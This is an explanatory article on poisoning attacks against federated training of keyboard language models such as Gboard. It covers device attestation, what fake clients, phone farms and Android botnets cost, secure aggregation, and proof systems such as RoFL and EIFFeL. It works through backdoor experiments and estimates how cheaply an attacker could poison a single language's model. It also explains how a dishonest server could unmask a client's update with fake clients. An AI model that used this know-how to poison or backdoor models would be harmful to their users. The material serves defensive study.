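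Sentinel prevents changes to the data during training, but if the text was false before the program loaded it, the logs won't contain any sign of it. Sentinel also assumes that the attacker gets in through software flaws. Zhang and colleagues leave a full defence against someone with physical access to further research, and the owner of a phone farm has physical access to every phone. The design weakens privacy too, because the server receives each client's update individually and can tell how much data a client has from the length of its report, which doubles when the number of training examples doubles.

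An earlier system starts checking when the device first records its data. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, introduce what they call a proof of stateful execution. It shows that a device ran a particular program, on particular inputs, starting from data that earlier approved programs had left behind. Their system, SLAPP, is for small devices such as smart electricity meters, and works in three stages:

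1. The server has the device empty its store of training data and prove that it has done so.
2. For each measurement, the server sends a signed request. The device runs the approved measuring program and adds the result to the store, and its secure hardware keeps a hash of the store.
3. The server sends the current model and asks for training. The secure hardware first checks that the store still matches the hash, and the device then trains without interruption.

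If all goes well, the hardware signs the result. Let $P$ be the whole contents of the device's program memory, $F$ the program that the server asked for, $I$ its inputs, $c$ a counter that rises with each request and $O$ the output. The proof is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\big(\mathrm{hash}(h \mid O)\big), \qquad h = \mathrm{hash}(P \mid F \mid I \mid c)$$

If malware alters a stored measurement, the store no longer matches its hash and the hardware does not produce a signature. If it alters the program or the output, the signature fails the server's check. The server never has access to the data. In the tests, SLAPP detected both a device that tampered with its data before training and one that changed the trained model.

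Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes report about 3% extra running time for training that takes 23 seconds. The percentage is higher for shorter training, because most of the overhead is fixed: the device has to hash its entire program memory every time. In their main test, a meter trained a tiny model on five days of hourly readings. Training took 3.1 seconds, and preparation added 0.65 seconds, or about a fifth.

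This would be hard to do on a phone keyboard. The server had to verify only 256 kilobytes of program memory on the test device, and the correct contents were known exactly. A phone has gigabytes of software that differs from one owner to the next. The meter also needed a signed request for each of its 120 readings, and a keyboard would need one each time the user typed something worth learning from. Training without interruption would freeze the phone, though an alternative suggested in the paper is to lock the relevant memory.

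Gboard's newer design avoids much of this because training no longer runs on the phone. But neither arrangement can establish that the data is true. SLAPP can prove that a reading came from the meter's sensor, but it explicitly excludes attackers who manipulate the hardware or what the sensor measures.

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes suggest combining SLAPP with a robust aggregation rule to reduce the damage from such physical attacks, but the rule would work only if something else limited the number of attackers.

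## What fake accounts and mobile botnets cost

Where neither attestation nor an aggregation rule keeps all attackers out, the price of a client limits how many an attacker can afford. Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on this when they argue that at most 0.1% of the clients in a production system are malicious. They discuss costs in one paragraph and give only one price, about $25 for a phone.

### Buying, renting or building a botnet

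To control many devices, an attacker can buy phones, and root them if he wants to fabricate updates. He can also pay for access to an existing botnet, which has to be large, undetected and able to give him administrative control of each device. Or he can build a botnet by compromising a popular app, or a software kit that many apps include, and then using unpatched security flaws to keep control of the phones.

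The attacker then has to keep the botnet working. Anti-malware services such as Google Play Protect look for his code, and anti-abuse services such as SafetyNet, the predecessor of Play Integrity, look for altered devices. A new release of the target app can break his version of the training code, and the provider often changes what it asks phones to compute. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore expect him to need a skilled engineering team, but they don't estimate what the team, evading detection or renting a botnet would cost.

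If the attacker buys his phones, the total cost in dollars is

$$C = E + 25\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}\,N$$

where $s$ is the malicious share he wants, $N$ is the number of genuine clients and $E$ covers the engineers and everything else that doesn't grow with the number of phones. The fraction is the one given earlier for fake clients.

Shejwalkar and colleagues set $N$ to roughly one billion, the number of Gboard installations. Many attack papers assume that a quarter of all clients are malicious, which for Gboard would mean 250 million devices. At $25 each, those would cost more than $6 billion, so the objection to such papers is convincing. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider shares of up to 0.01% practical for model poisoning and up to 0.1% for data poisoning. The first limit takes about 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million, and the second takes a million phones, or $25 million. A government or a large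 competitor might pay either sum, though a prankster would not.

### The bill for one language

An attacker who targets one Gboard model faces far fewer than a billion devices, because Google trains separate models for different languages and countries. Xu and colleagues estimated how many devices were available for twelve of these combinations, and their estimates add up to about 75 million. The table compares the cost of the phones alone for five of the combinations with the cost for a billion installations.

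| Population | Devices | 0.01% share | 0.1% share | 1% share | 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Gboard installations | 1 billion | $2.5 million | $25 million | $253 million | $2.8 billion |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | $42,000 | $415,000 | $4.2 million | $46 million |
| English, United States | 13 million | $33,000 | $325,000 | $3.3 million | $36 million |
| German, Germany | 3.24 million | $8,100 | $81,000 | $818,000 | $9.0 million |
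| English, United Kingdom | 2.38 million | $6,000 | $60,000 | $601,000 | $6.6 million |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | $2,100 | $21,000 | $210,000 | $2.3 million |

For the model used in Portugal, a 0.01% share costs about as much as a good laptop, or 1/1,200 of what the same share of a billion installations costs. Even a 10% share of the Portuguese installations, which Shejwalkar and colleagues call impractical, costs less than 0.01% of the billion. Once one model is finished, the attacker can reuse the phones for the next by changing their language settings, provided that they also appear to be in the right country.

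Xu and colleagues could not measure the populations precisely. They estimate 13 million for one US English model and 15 million for another. An error of 2 million changes the cost by a few thousand dollars at the lowest share, which matters little compared with the difference between one language's population and a billion installations.

A phone that is always charging may also have more influence than an ordinary phone. Training the model for Portugal took 530 rounds of at least 6,500 updates each, an average of at least 4.2 updates per device in the population. No phone that followed the rules contributed more than eight times. If the attacker's phones all contributed eight times, each would have nearly twice the average influence, and he could supply 0.01% of the updates with 43 phones instead of 83.

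Doublespeed, a marketing firm, has already assembled enough phones for such an attack. Its farm of about 1,100 phones would cost $27,500 at $25 each and make up 0.13% of the population for Portugal. In the experiments described earlier, norm bounding kept the general loss of accuracy below one point at such a share, so the main danger would be to particular phrases.

Shejwalkar and colleagues give no source for their price of $25, which doesn't cover electricity, space or the people who replace broken phones. Where the server requires attestation, $25 buys either an unaltered phone, which is limited to data poisoning, or a rooted one, which needs some way around the attestation check.

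A provider can raise an attacker's costs by requiring Play Integrity's "strong" label. On Android 13 or later, the label requires security updates that a phone this cheap may no longer receive. An attacker could still look for phones that run Android 12, unless the provider excluded everyone with such a phone.

### What an account costs

Fake accounts are far more common than anyone has shown fake clients to be. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention adversaries with millions of fake accounts, citing a November 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion of them that year. This figure counts removals, and a spammer adds to it again whenever a replacement account is shut down, so it doesn't measure how many fake accounts were in use at once. It does suggest that people can create them very cheaply.

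The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) presents an index of what vendors charge to get past the text-message check on more than 500 platforms. The Cambridge researchers identified 17 vendors, narrowed them to the ten with the most traffic, and use four at a time to calculate the index. Their paper in *Science*, *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, analyses a year of these prices, up to July 2025.

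The average price of one verification was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the two high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. By platform, the worldwide average was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and $0.12 for Amazon, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

Some of these purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of phone number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies them as business numbers, and many platforms block them. Numbers from physical SIM cards are much harder to tell from those of ordinary customers. If a buyer paid 8 cents for every attempt and 21% worked, each success would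 cost 38 cents, still about one sixty-fifth of the price of a $25 phone.

Large orders may cost more per account. In the month before national elections, the average price of an account rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because of demand from influence campaigns. Both apps show other users a phone number, so a campaign aimed at one country needs numbers from that country. Facebook account prices had no such link with elections, since a buyer can register the accounts anywhere.

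Government policy can also change these prices, which are about 60 times higher in Japan than in Russia. In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, and the researchers suggest using the index to track its effects. Even a Japanese phone number costs much less than a phone. An attacker would need about 35,500 fakes to make up 0.1% of the clients for Google's Japanese keyboard model. If the provider asked only for a Japanese phone number, the verifications would cost about $175,000, while 35,500 phones at $25 each would cost $888,000.

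These prices don't apply directly to Gboard, where having an account doesn't make someone a training client. According to Zhang and colleagues, a phone's request to the training service carries an access key that isn't specific to the device and an attestation token that contains no device identifier. To get valid tokens, an attacker therefore has to pay for hardware, at least if each phone can supply tokens for only one client.

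Unless each phone is limited to one client, attestation may add very little to an attacker's costs. In the earlier example, where the attacker could make a genuine phone attest to other clients' updates, one phone served 240 clients a day. At that rate, a $25 phone costs about 10 cents per client, the same as a verified account on X. The limit would make each client 240 times more expensive for the attacker and cost an honest user nothing.

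### Three large botnets

The table of phone prices excludes hijacked devices because their owners paid for them. Since 2025, investigators have reported three very large botnets of Android devices.

| Botnet | Reported size | Devices | Known period of activity | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADBOX 2.0 | Over 10 million | Uncertified TV boxes, tablets, projectors and car displays | Reported in 2025 | Google lawsuit, July 2025 |
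| Kimwolf | 1 to 2 million | Mostly uncertified Android TV boxes | On Android from about August 2025 | Action against its servers, March 2026 |
| XCPE | Over 1.3 million | TV set-top boxes, at least some of them certified | From at least 2024 | Google and partners took down its servers in autumn 2026 |

Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) calls BadBox 2.0 the largest known botnet of internet-connected TVs. The devices ran the open-source version of Android, which lacks Google's security protections, and criminals infected them with malware before they were sold. TechRadar's *Google sues alleged hackers behind BadBox 2.0 botnet* adds that some devices were infected later by deceptive apps. Google's lawsuit accuses 25 unnamed people in China of running the scheme.

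Kimwolf grew out of Aisuru, a botnet that had infected other connected devices since August 2024. It moved to Android TV boxes around August 2025, according to Unit 42, a research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Kimwolf's operators rented it out for attacks that flood a target with traffic until the target stops working. After opponents tried to take down its servers in December, the developers added a function to resist such attempts. Unit 42 found the new version in February 2026.

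In March, the U.S. Justice Department joined Canadian and German authorities in an operation against the servers behind Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets. Together, the four botnets included more than three million devices, according to the official notice reprinted in Alaska Native News' *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets for attacks targeting victims worldwide*. Two months later, Canadian police arrested a man accused of running Kimwolf, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026).

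Estimates of Kimwolf's size vary considerably. The Hacker News (2025) reported a count of 1.8 million devices by the Chinese research lab XLab. A few weeks later, Krebs on Security (2026) reported a figure of more than 2 million from the security firm Synthient. US prosecutors have since cited more than one million. Akamai, which helped with the operation in March, cites an estimate of 1 to 4 million for Kimwolf and Aisuru together. These figures are only precise enough to compare orders of magnitude.

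Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* says with high confidence that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of Android devices, built a backdoor into its own products and sold access to criminals. The criminals used the boxes to commit advertising fraud, install more malware and route other people's internet traffic through the owners' homes. Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own devices* dates the malware to 2024 or earlier and reports that Synthient considers the figure of 1.3 million conservative.

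Shejwalkar and colleagues did not list a manufacturer infecting its own products as a way of getting a botnet. Such a manufacturer doesn't need to buy devices or break into them, and its customers pay for the hardware. Google says that Videostrong's operation ran for years across many models and brands, so the earnings evidently covered the cost of keeping the malware hidden.

All three botnets are much larger than one would expect from the cost account. For a billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 devices. XCPE had at least 13 times that number and BADBOX 2.0 at least 100 times. If all the botnets' devices could train Gboard models, attackers would already have had far more than the practical maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose.

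### Whether the hijacked devices could train a model

BADBOX 2.0's devices were uncertified, so they would almost certainly fail a check that requires a certified system, as Play Integrity's "device" label does. Gboard uses an internal Google service that Zhang and colleagues describe only as similar to Play Integrity, so its exact rules aren't public. Phones and TV boxes with Google's protections seem to have escaped the malware. SecurityWeek's *Google Sues Operators of 10-Million-Device Badbox 2.0 Botnet* attributes this to updates to Play Protect.

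The same reasoning applies to most of Kimwolf. Synthient found that two-thirds of the infected devices were Android TV boxes with no built-in security or authentication, and ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026) describes the boxes as non-certified. The photo frames and web cameras that prosecutors mention are even less likely to pass attestation. XLab also counted tablets, and any certified ones could be an exception, but none of these counts lists certified tablets separately.

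A provider that doesn't require attestation has much less protection. Mozaffari and colleagues imagined an attack using hijacked traffic cameras, but TV boxes that already run Android would suit it better. If a system had 0.83 million genuine clients, as many as the Gboard model for Portugal, but didn't require attestation, one in a hundred BADBOX 2.0 devices would be enough to make up 11% of its clients.

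There is some evidence that a botnet's operators have tried a Sybil attack outside federated learning. According to Hive Security, an unsigned blog, Kimwolf launched one in February 2026 on I2P, a network that hides its users' identities, to try to control the botnet through it. If that is correct, devices that could not pass Google's checks were still useful as fake participants in a network that anyone can join.

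XCPE is more worrying because some of the infected boxes carried Google's Android certification, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. Google's tests missed the malicious part because Videostrong had disguised its code and loaded that part only after a box first started up.

Such a box might well pass attestation too, because the attacker was also the manufacturer that approved its system. The malware also ran with the privileges of the operating system, which attestation relies on to identify the app. An operator might therefore be able to pass off an altered app as genuine and send any updates he chose. This is an inference from how attestation works. Google has not reported that anyone used these boxes against a federated model.

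The operators could have poisoned an app's data without altering the app. They could inject keystrokes and take live screenshots, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026), and install apps without the owner noticing, according to Mediasat's *Google accuses Videostrong of infecting 1.3 million TV boxes* (2026). A TV box is also usually plugged in and connected to home internet, so it would often meet the training conditions that Bonawitz and colleagues described. Fewer than one box in 1,500 would have been enough to make up 0.1% of the population for Portugal.

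Several things could still have stopped them. People type little on a television, and a provider might not use TV boxes to train a phone keyboard. XCPE switched off Play Protect, which a developer can detect through Play Integrity unless the malware falsifies the result. From August 2026 the operators also installed new components that wrote themselves into the protected part of the system, a change that a start-up check might reveal. Google has since banned Videostrong from making certified devices and tightened its own checks on the software of certified TV devices.

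Cases involving phones are much smaller. Mediasat reports that in October 2026 Bitdefender found malware preinstalled on thousands of cheap Android phones, but doesn't say whether the phones were certified. A few thousand phones would be negligible among a billion. If they were all in Portugal, they could be several times 0.1% of that population, though malware on cheap phones is unlikely to be so concentrated.

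The record so far therefore supports Shejwalkar and colleagues on phones, but for a different reason from the one they stress. Criminals can afford botnets of millions of devices, but they have built them mainly from TV boxes, which either fail attestation or may not take part in training a phone keyboard. An undetected botnet of phones would not appear in this record, and XCPE ran for about two years before Google and its partners shut it down.

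Botnets also last long enough to affect training. Kimwolf had been on Android devices for about seven months when authorities moved against its servers. A takedown after half a year would be too late for Google's Japanese keyboard model, which took 38 days to train under the old design and about six days of uploads under the new one. Google Threat Intelligence Group also warns that the criminals behind such networks work as a connected supply chain, so removing one botnet doesn't end the business. Google expected that shutting down the servers of XCPE's customers would cut off their access to at least 10 million other infected devices.

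Residential internet addresses make a botnet harder to trace. XCPE's customers sold connections through their victims' homes. An attacker who bought such connections could make emulators in one building appear to be in thousands of households. Zhang and colleagues state that Gboard's training service discards each request's internet address and attestation token before it combines the updates. This protects users' privacy, but it means any check on where requests come from has to happen as they arrive.

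### Engineers and AI

Engineering makes up a larger share of an attack's total cost when the phones cost less. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineering team costs $500,000. That would be a sixth of the total for the attack on a billion installations, where the phones cost $2.5 million, and nearly all of the total for a 0.01% share in Portugal, where they cost $2,100. If AI systems halved the cost of the engineering, the first attack would become 8% cheaper and the second 50% cheaper.

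AI has probably reduced this cost. Much of the team's work is comparing versions of an app, finding what has changed and rewriting code to match. AI systems can now help with these ordinary programming tasks. But this is an inference from their general coding ability, and it doesn't show how much cheaper an attack on a federated system has become.

Even without AI, some of the work may have been easier than the cost account suggests. Zhang and colleagues say that Gboard contacts the training service through client software whose source code Google has published. An attacker can read that code without reverse-engineering it, but would still have to work out what the attestation service accepts.

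Better programming doesn't let an emulator sign with a key that exists only inside genuine phones. AI could still weaken attestation by finding flaws that let an attacker take over a phone after it has started up or extract its key. Better tools for finding flaws would also help companies fix them, but a $25 phone that no longer receives updates would benefit least.

Data poisoning needs much less engineering because the attacker leaves the official app unaltered, and the provider's updates keep its training code current. Under Gboard's newer design, the phone doesn't train the model, so the attacker has even less to keep up to date.

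The attacker does need believable text, and AI clearly helps him write it. University of Cambridge researchers say that generative AI lets bots vary their messages and sound more human, and they mention a network of 1,140 X accounts that used it to hold automated conversations. The same tools could write different text for each phone in a farm, all of it favouring the same product. That would probably make the resulting updates harder for a filter such as FoolsGold to catch.

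## What secure aggregation hides, and from whom

A filter such as FoolsGold needs each client's individual update, but an update can reveal what the phone's owner typed. Keyboard models commonly have at least one parameter for each word in the vocabulary, and training changes it only if the word occurs in the phone's text. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that anyone who sees the update can list the recently typed words by looking for entries that aren't zero. The server needs only the sum of the updates to compute their average. It can learn from the sum that somebody in the group typed a word, but not who.

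Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the clients' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes the protocol that Google adopted and later systems built on.

### Masks that cancel

Suppose three clients hold the values 3, 5 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 4, clients 1 and 3 on 7, and clients 2 and 3 on 2. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

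| Client | Value | Masks | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +4, +7 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | −4, +2 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | −7, −2 | 0 |
| Sum | 17 | 0 | 17 |

Masks this small don't hide much. In the real protocol, a mask can be any number from 0 to $R-1$, and all sums wrap around at $R$, as hours do on a clock. If $R$ is 1,000 and the masks are 412, 705 and 268, the server receives 120, 861 and 36. These add up to 1,017, which wraps around to 17. Whatever a client's value is, the number it sends is, on its own, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999.

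An update can have millions of entries, and each entry needs its own mask. Exchanging masks of that length between every pair of phones would take too much traffic, so the phones exchange short public keys instead. Each phone in a pair combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both get the same secret number, called a seed. Each phone then uses a pseudorandom generator to expand the seed into a mask as long as the update.

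### Phones that drop out

If client 2 loses its connection before sending anything, the server has 14 and 0, which add up to 14. The remaining two clients' unmasked values add up to 12. The sums differ because client 2's masks no longer cancel, and the server needs those masks to correct its sum.

The clients prepare for this by splitting their private keys into shares, using a method invented by Adi Shamir. To share the number 6 so that any two people can recover it, a client could draw the line $6 + 5x$ and hand out its heights at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 11, 16 and 21. Any two points determine the line and therefore its height at $x = 0$, which is 6, while one point gives no information about that height. (The real method uses arithmetic that wraps around, and curves when more than two shares are needed.) Each client gives every other client one share of its key, encrypted so that the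 server can pass it on without reading it. If client 2 disappears, the others send the server their shares of its key, and the server reconstructs the key and uses it to remove the leftover masks.

If client 2 was only slow, its masked value of 3 may arrive just after the server has reconstructed its key. The server can then remove the masks and read the original value, 5. A dishonest server could do the same to any client by falsely claiming that it had dropped out.

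Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with a second, personal mask, whose seed each client also splits into shares. If client 2's personal mask is 6, it sends 9 instead of 3, and a server that removes the pairwise masks gets 11, which still hides the 5. The full formula for the masked update $y_u$ of client $u$ is

$$y_u = x_u + \mathrm{PRG}(b_u) + \sum_{v>u}\mathrm{PRG}(s_{u,v}) - \sum_{v<u}\mathrm{PRG}(s_{u,v}) \pmod R$$

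where $x_u$ is the update, $b_u$ is the personal seed, $s_{u,v}$ is the seed that $u$ and $v$ have in common, and PRG is the generator. At the end, the surviving clients give the server shares of the personal seed for each client that finished and shares of the private key for each client that dropped out. An honest client never gives both for the same client.

The threshold, the number of shares needed to recover a secret, must be more than half the clients if the server may lie about who dropped out. Otherwise the server could tell half the clients that a particular client had finished and the other half that it had not, and collect enough shares of both of that client's secrets. If up to a third of the clients may also be helping the server, the threshold rises to just over two-thirds, or 334 in a group of 500. Clients without the server's help learn nothing about one another's updates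 at any threshold. What the server learns depends on how many clients it controls, which matters when it creates fake clients itself.

A high threshold lets fake clients disrupt training. In a group of 500 with a threshold of 334, 167 fakes can wait until everyone has sent a masked update and then stop responding. The 333 honest phones that remain are too few for the server to recover the sum, so it loses their work.

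Even a smaller number of dropouts slows the server considerably, because it has to regenerate the mask each missing client shared with each remaining one. In the 2017 tests with 500 clients and 100,000 entries per update, the server took 2 seconds with no dropouts, 62 seconds with 10% and 143 seconds with 30%. The phones' extra traffic was modest. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit entries, a phone exchanged 1.73 times as much data as it would have without protection.

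Bonawitz and colleagues report that Google's 2019 system limited each secure sum to hundreds of phones because of the server's workload. For larger rounds, the system split the phones into groups, computed a secure sum for each group, and added those sums together without further protection. They describe the protocol as a safeguard against an "honest but curious" attacker, such as someone who can read the memory of a server that is running the protocol correctly.

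### A false value in the sum

Suppose that client 3 submits 900 instead of 9. With the larger masks, the server receives 120, 861 and 927, and the sum comes to 908. If honest values are always below 10, the server can tell that something is wrong, but it can't tell which client is responsible. Client 1 could have sent 894, or client 2 could have sent 896. The masked values don't help identify the client, since even client 2's honest value of 5 arrived as 861.

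The 2017 paper suggests repeating such a round with different clients. This works if malicious clients are rare and their updates are obviously wrong. But client 3 could double its value to 18. The sum would then be 26, which three honest clients could also produce with values of 9, 9 and 8.

A real system makes $R$ just large enough to hold the largest possible honest sum, which limits a false value only very loosely. In a group of 500, a single client can still enter a number 500 times the honest maximum.

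The protocol therefore keeps the inputs private but doesn't check whether they are true. Bonawitz and colleagues claim only that it preserves privacy when clients are malicious, and say that guaranteeing a correct result is much harder. *SAFELearning* (2021) makes the same point about backdoors, explaining that an attacker can submit any parameters because the protocol hides each client's model.

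Secure aggregation also rules out most of the defences described so far, because the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, FoolsGold and FLTrust all have to examine individual updates. A server could in principle split a round into groups, compare the group sums and discard the unusual ones. But discarding a group of 500 because of one malicious client also discards 499 honest updates. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, about 5% of such groups contain at least one. If 1% are malicious, more than 99% do, which leaves hardly any clean groups for comparison.

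A provider can also choose not to use secure aggregation. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to protect phones' votes for new words. One is secure aggregation, and the other is a server that receives the individual votes but keeps them only briefly and stores just the totals. That server could run a filter before deleting the votes, but users would have to trust the provider's controls on who can see individual votes.

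### Where the limit on updates applies

Norm bounding is easier to combine with secure aggregation than the other rules, because it doesn't compare clients with one another. But it still requires measuring the norm of each update, and secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. The simplest solution is for each phone to limit the norm of its own update before masking it, as in the Gboard system that Xu and colleagues described.

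A client with altered software can ignore that limit, so norm bounding on the phone depends on attestation to keep such clients out.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, tested what one client can do when the server doesn't limit the size of updates. They trained one model on handwritten digits, with 30 clients per round, and another on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 40. In the fifth round, one client tried to plant a backdoor. It multiplied its update by 30 to make the digit model read 7s as 1s, and by 100 to make the photograph model classify green cars as birds. Both backdoors worked after that single round. When the server enforced a suitable limit, the attack failed, even in three versions designed to get around such limits.

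If only the phone enforces the limit, attestation has to work almost perfectly. If attestation lets through one client with altered software for every 10,000 clients, 39% of rounds with 5,000 clients would include at least one client that no limit applies to. An attacker with a leaked attestation key could create far more of these clients.

Gboard's newer design avoids this problem by shortening the updates inside a trusted execution environment on the server. If training stays on the phones, the provider needs another way to check updates it isn't allowed to see.

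### Proofs about hidden updates

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a hidden value meets a condition without revealing anything else about it. Each client could attach a proof that its masked update is within the limit. In 2017 Bonawitz and colleagues considered this but estimated that a single proof would need more resources than the rest of the protocol. Two later systems made such proofs practical, at least on a small scale.

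RoFL replaces the simple masks with commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. For an entry $w$ and a mask $r$, the client sends

$$C = g^{w}h^{r}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public and belong to a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work back from $C$ to $w$. The client can't later claim that the envelope contained a different number. When the server multiplies all the commitments together, the exponents add up:

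$$\prod_i C_i = g^{\sum_i w_i}\,h^{\sum_i r_i}$$

The server learns the sum of the masks through secure aggregation and uses it to divide out the second factor. It can then find the sum of the entries by searching, because that sum is small. Each client also sends $g^{r}$, where $r$ is its mask, so the server can check that the masks in the commitments add up to the total it was given.

The client then proves that each entry lies in the permitted range. For example, the whole numbers from 0 to 255 are those that can be written with eight binary digits, so the client proves that it knows eight digits, each 0 or 1, that make up the number in the envelope. RoFL uses a technique called Bulletproofs to combine the range proofs for all the entries into one short proof.

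Limiting each entry takes less computation than limiting the length of the whole update, but it is also weaker, because an update with a million entries, all at the limit $B$, has a length of $1{,}000B$. To enforce a length limit, the server has the client prove that the squares of its entries add up to less than a certain total. Large entries can pass this check because the arithmetic wraps around. If numbers wrap to 0 at 1,000, an entry of 100 has a square of 10,000, which counts as 0. RoFL prevents this by also requiring a proof that every entry is small.

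*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has the clients check one another's updates. Each client splits its update and its proof into shares and gives one share of each to every other client. The clients run the check on their shares, and the server combines their answers, then adds up only the updates that passed. The check can be any calculation on a single update that consists of additions and multiplications. It can limit the update's length, or it can be a test such as Zeno++, which compares the update with one the server computes from its own data. It can't be FoolsGold, because FoolsGold has to compare clients' updates with one another.

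### What the proofs cost

| | RoFL | EIFFeL |
|---|---|---|
| What a client can prove | Each entry, or the whole update's length, is within a limit | Its update meets any condition built from additions and multiplications |
| Who checks | The server | The other clients, under the server's supervision |
| Reported time | 5.5 seconds to prove and 0.57 to check 8,192 entries | 2.4 seconds per round on MNIST |
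| Test setting | 48 clients, models of 19,000 to 818,000 parameters | 100 clients, 10% of them malicious |
| Malicious clients it can withstand | No fixed maximum for checking the proofs | Fewer than a third |

The times in the table aren't directly comparable, because the RoFL figures are for one client's update on a rented server with 16 virtual processors, while the EIFFeL figure is for a whole round with a small model.

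The time and bandwidth RoFL needs grow in proportion to the size of the model. Google's next-word model had about 1.4 million parameters in 2019, 171 times as many as the model in the timing test. At that rate, the same machine would take 16 minutes to generate the proof for one update, and a phone would take longer. The client would send about 270 megabytes. Checking the updates from 6,500 phones would take a single server about a week, although many servers could divide the work.

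Lycklama and colleagues reduce these costs in several ways. When the limit applies to each entry separately, the server can check a random sample, which it chooses only after the client has sealed its envelopes. If 1% of the entries are too large, a sample of 1,000 misses all of them about once in 23,000 attempts. An attacker who changes only a few entries would usually escape detection, but would find it hard to do much damage. Sampling doesn't work for the limit on length, because one oversized entry is enough to exploit the wrap-around. For that limit, RoFL can train a smaller set of parameters from which the server computes the full update.

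The server can also start the next round before it finishes checking the last one, and go back if a proof turns out to be false. Lycklama and colleagues expect false proofs to be infrequent. But an attacker with a supply of fake clients could submit a false proof every round and force the server to keep going back. RoFL flags a client that fails the check, but if the system has no lasting identifiers, the attacker can return as a new client.

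EIFFeL's overhead depends more on the number of clients. Each client sends every other client a share as long as its whole update, so it sends 99 shares when there are 100 clients and would send 6,499 if there were 6,500. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues had rejected this kind of protocol because it would use too much of a phone's data allowance.

EIFFeL also becomes less safe as the number of fakes grows. Let $n$ be the number of clients and $m$ the number of malicious ones the server expects. Any $m+1$ shares are enough to recover an update. The malicious clients may return false answers, and the server can correct $m$ of them only if

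$$2m < n - m$$

which means that $m$ must be less than a third of $n$. An attacker with more fake clients than the server expected can also pool their shares. In a round of 100 clients set up for 10 malicious ones, 11 fakes could reconstruct the update of any honest client, without help from the server. A Sybil attack would then be a threat to privacy as well as to the model.

### Many valid updates

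A proof of validity limits what each client can send but not how many clients one person can run. Suppose every client has to prove that its value lies between −10 and 10. Client 3's value of 900 would fail the check, but an attacker could add fake clients that each send −10 and pass.

The three honest clients, with values of 3, 5 and 9, have an average of about 5.7. One fake client sending −10 lowers the average to 1.75, and a second lowers it to −0.6. With seven fakes, the average is −5.3, close to the negative of the honest average. The server has ten valid proofs and a sum of −53, which ten honest clients could also have produced.

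Lycklama and colleagues measured this effect with neural networks. They set the limit at 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates and varied the number of malicious clients in each round. The backdoor that turned 7s into 1s almost never worked with two malicious clients out of 30, but it worked more than half the time with eight. On the photographs, the attacker had to control half the clients in each round to succeed as often.

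Attackers needed far fewer malicious clients to plant a backdoor for rare inputs, which few honest clients have. One malicious client among the 30 in each round taught the model to read European-style 7s, which are uncommon in the data, as 1s. After 75 rounds, the backdoor worked half the time. A similar attack on photographs of one airline's planes took 500 rounds with one malicious client in 40. An attacker can also make common inputs rare by adding an artificial mark to them.

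In these tests, data poisoning was at least half as successful as model poisoning. A phone farm that poisons data by feeding false text to unaltered phones would pass both attestation and the proof check, because the genuine app would shorten each poisoned update and produce a valid proof for it.

The limit can also depend on clients being honest. In RoFL, the server can base the limit on the median of the update lengths that clients report, without checking those reports. This is safe while fewer than half the reports are false. If most clients are fake, they can raise the limit and then truthfully prove that their oversized updates comply with it. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Deshmukh, 2024) proposes two other theoretical Sybil attacks on RoFL.

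Lycklama and colleagues still consider norm bounds very useful in practice, because they stop attacks that let one client take over the model in one round. They think an attacker is unlikely to have a client in round after round, since this would take more than 1% of all clients, or hundreds of thousands of devices in a large system. But in the smallest Gboard population, 1% would be about 8,100 fakes. To have one client in every 30 on average, as in the experiment with the European 7s, an attacker would need about 27,600.

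## When the server creates the fake clients

Outsiders use fake clients to change the model, but a dishonest provider running the training could use them to read a client's update, which secure aggregation is supposed to hide. Adding fake clients is much easier for the provider than for an outsider, because the provider's server decides who takes part in each round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that a malicious server could simulate a large number of clients, or favour phones it knows are compromised.

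### Ninety-nine known updates

Suppose a round has 100 clients and the server invented 99 of them. In one entry of the update, the real phone's value is 5 and the fakes' values add up to 412. The masks cancel and the server receives the sum, 417. It subtracts 412 to get the phone's 5, and does the same for every other entry. If all the fakes send zeros, the sum is the phone's update.

The phone cannot detect that the other 99 clients are fake, because it receives 99 public keys, agrees on 99 masks and sends out 99 encrypted shares, just as it would with real phones.

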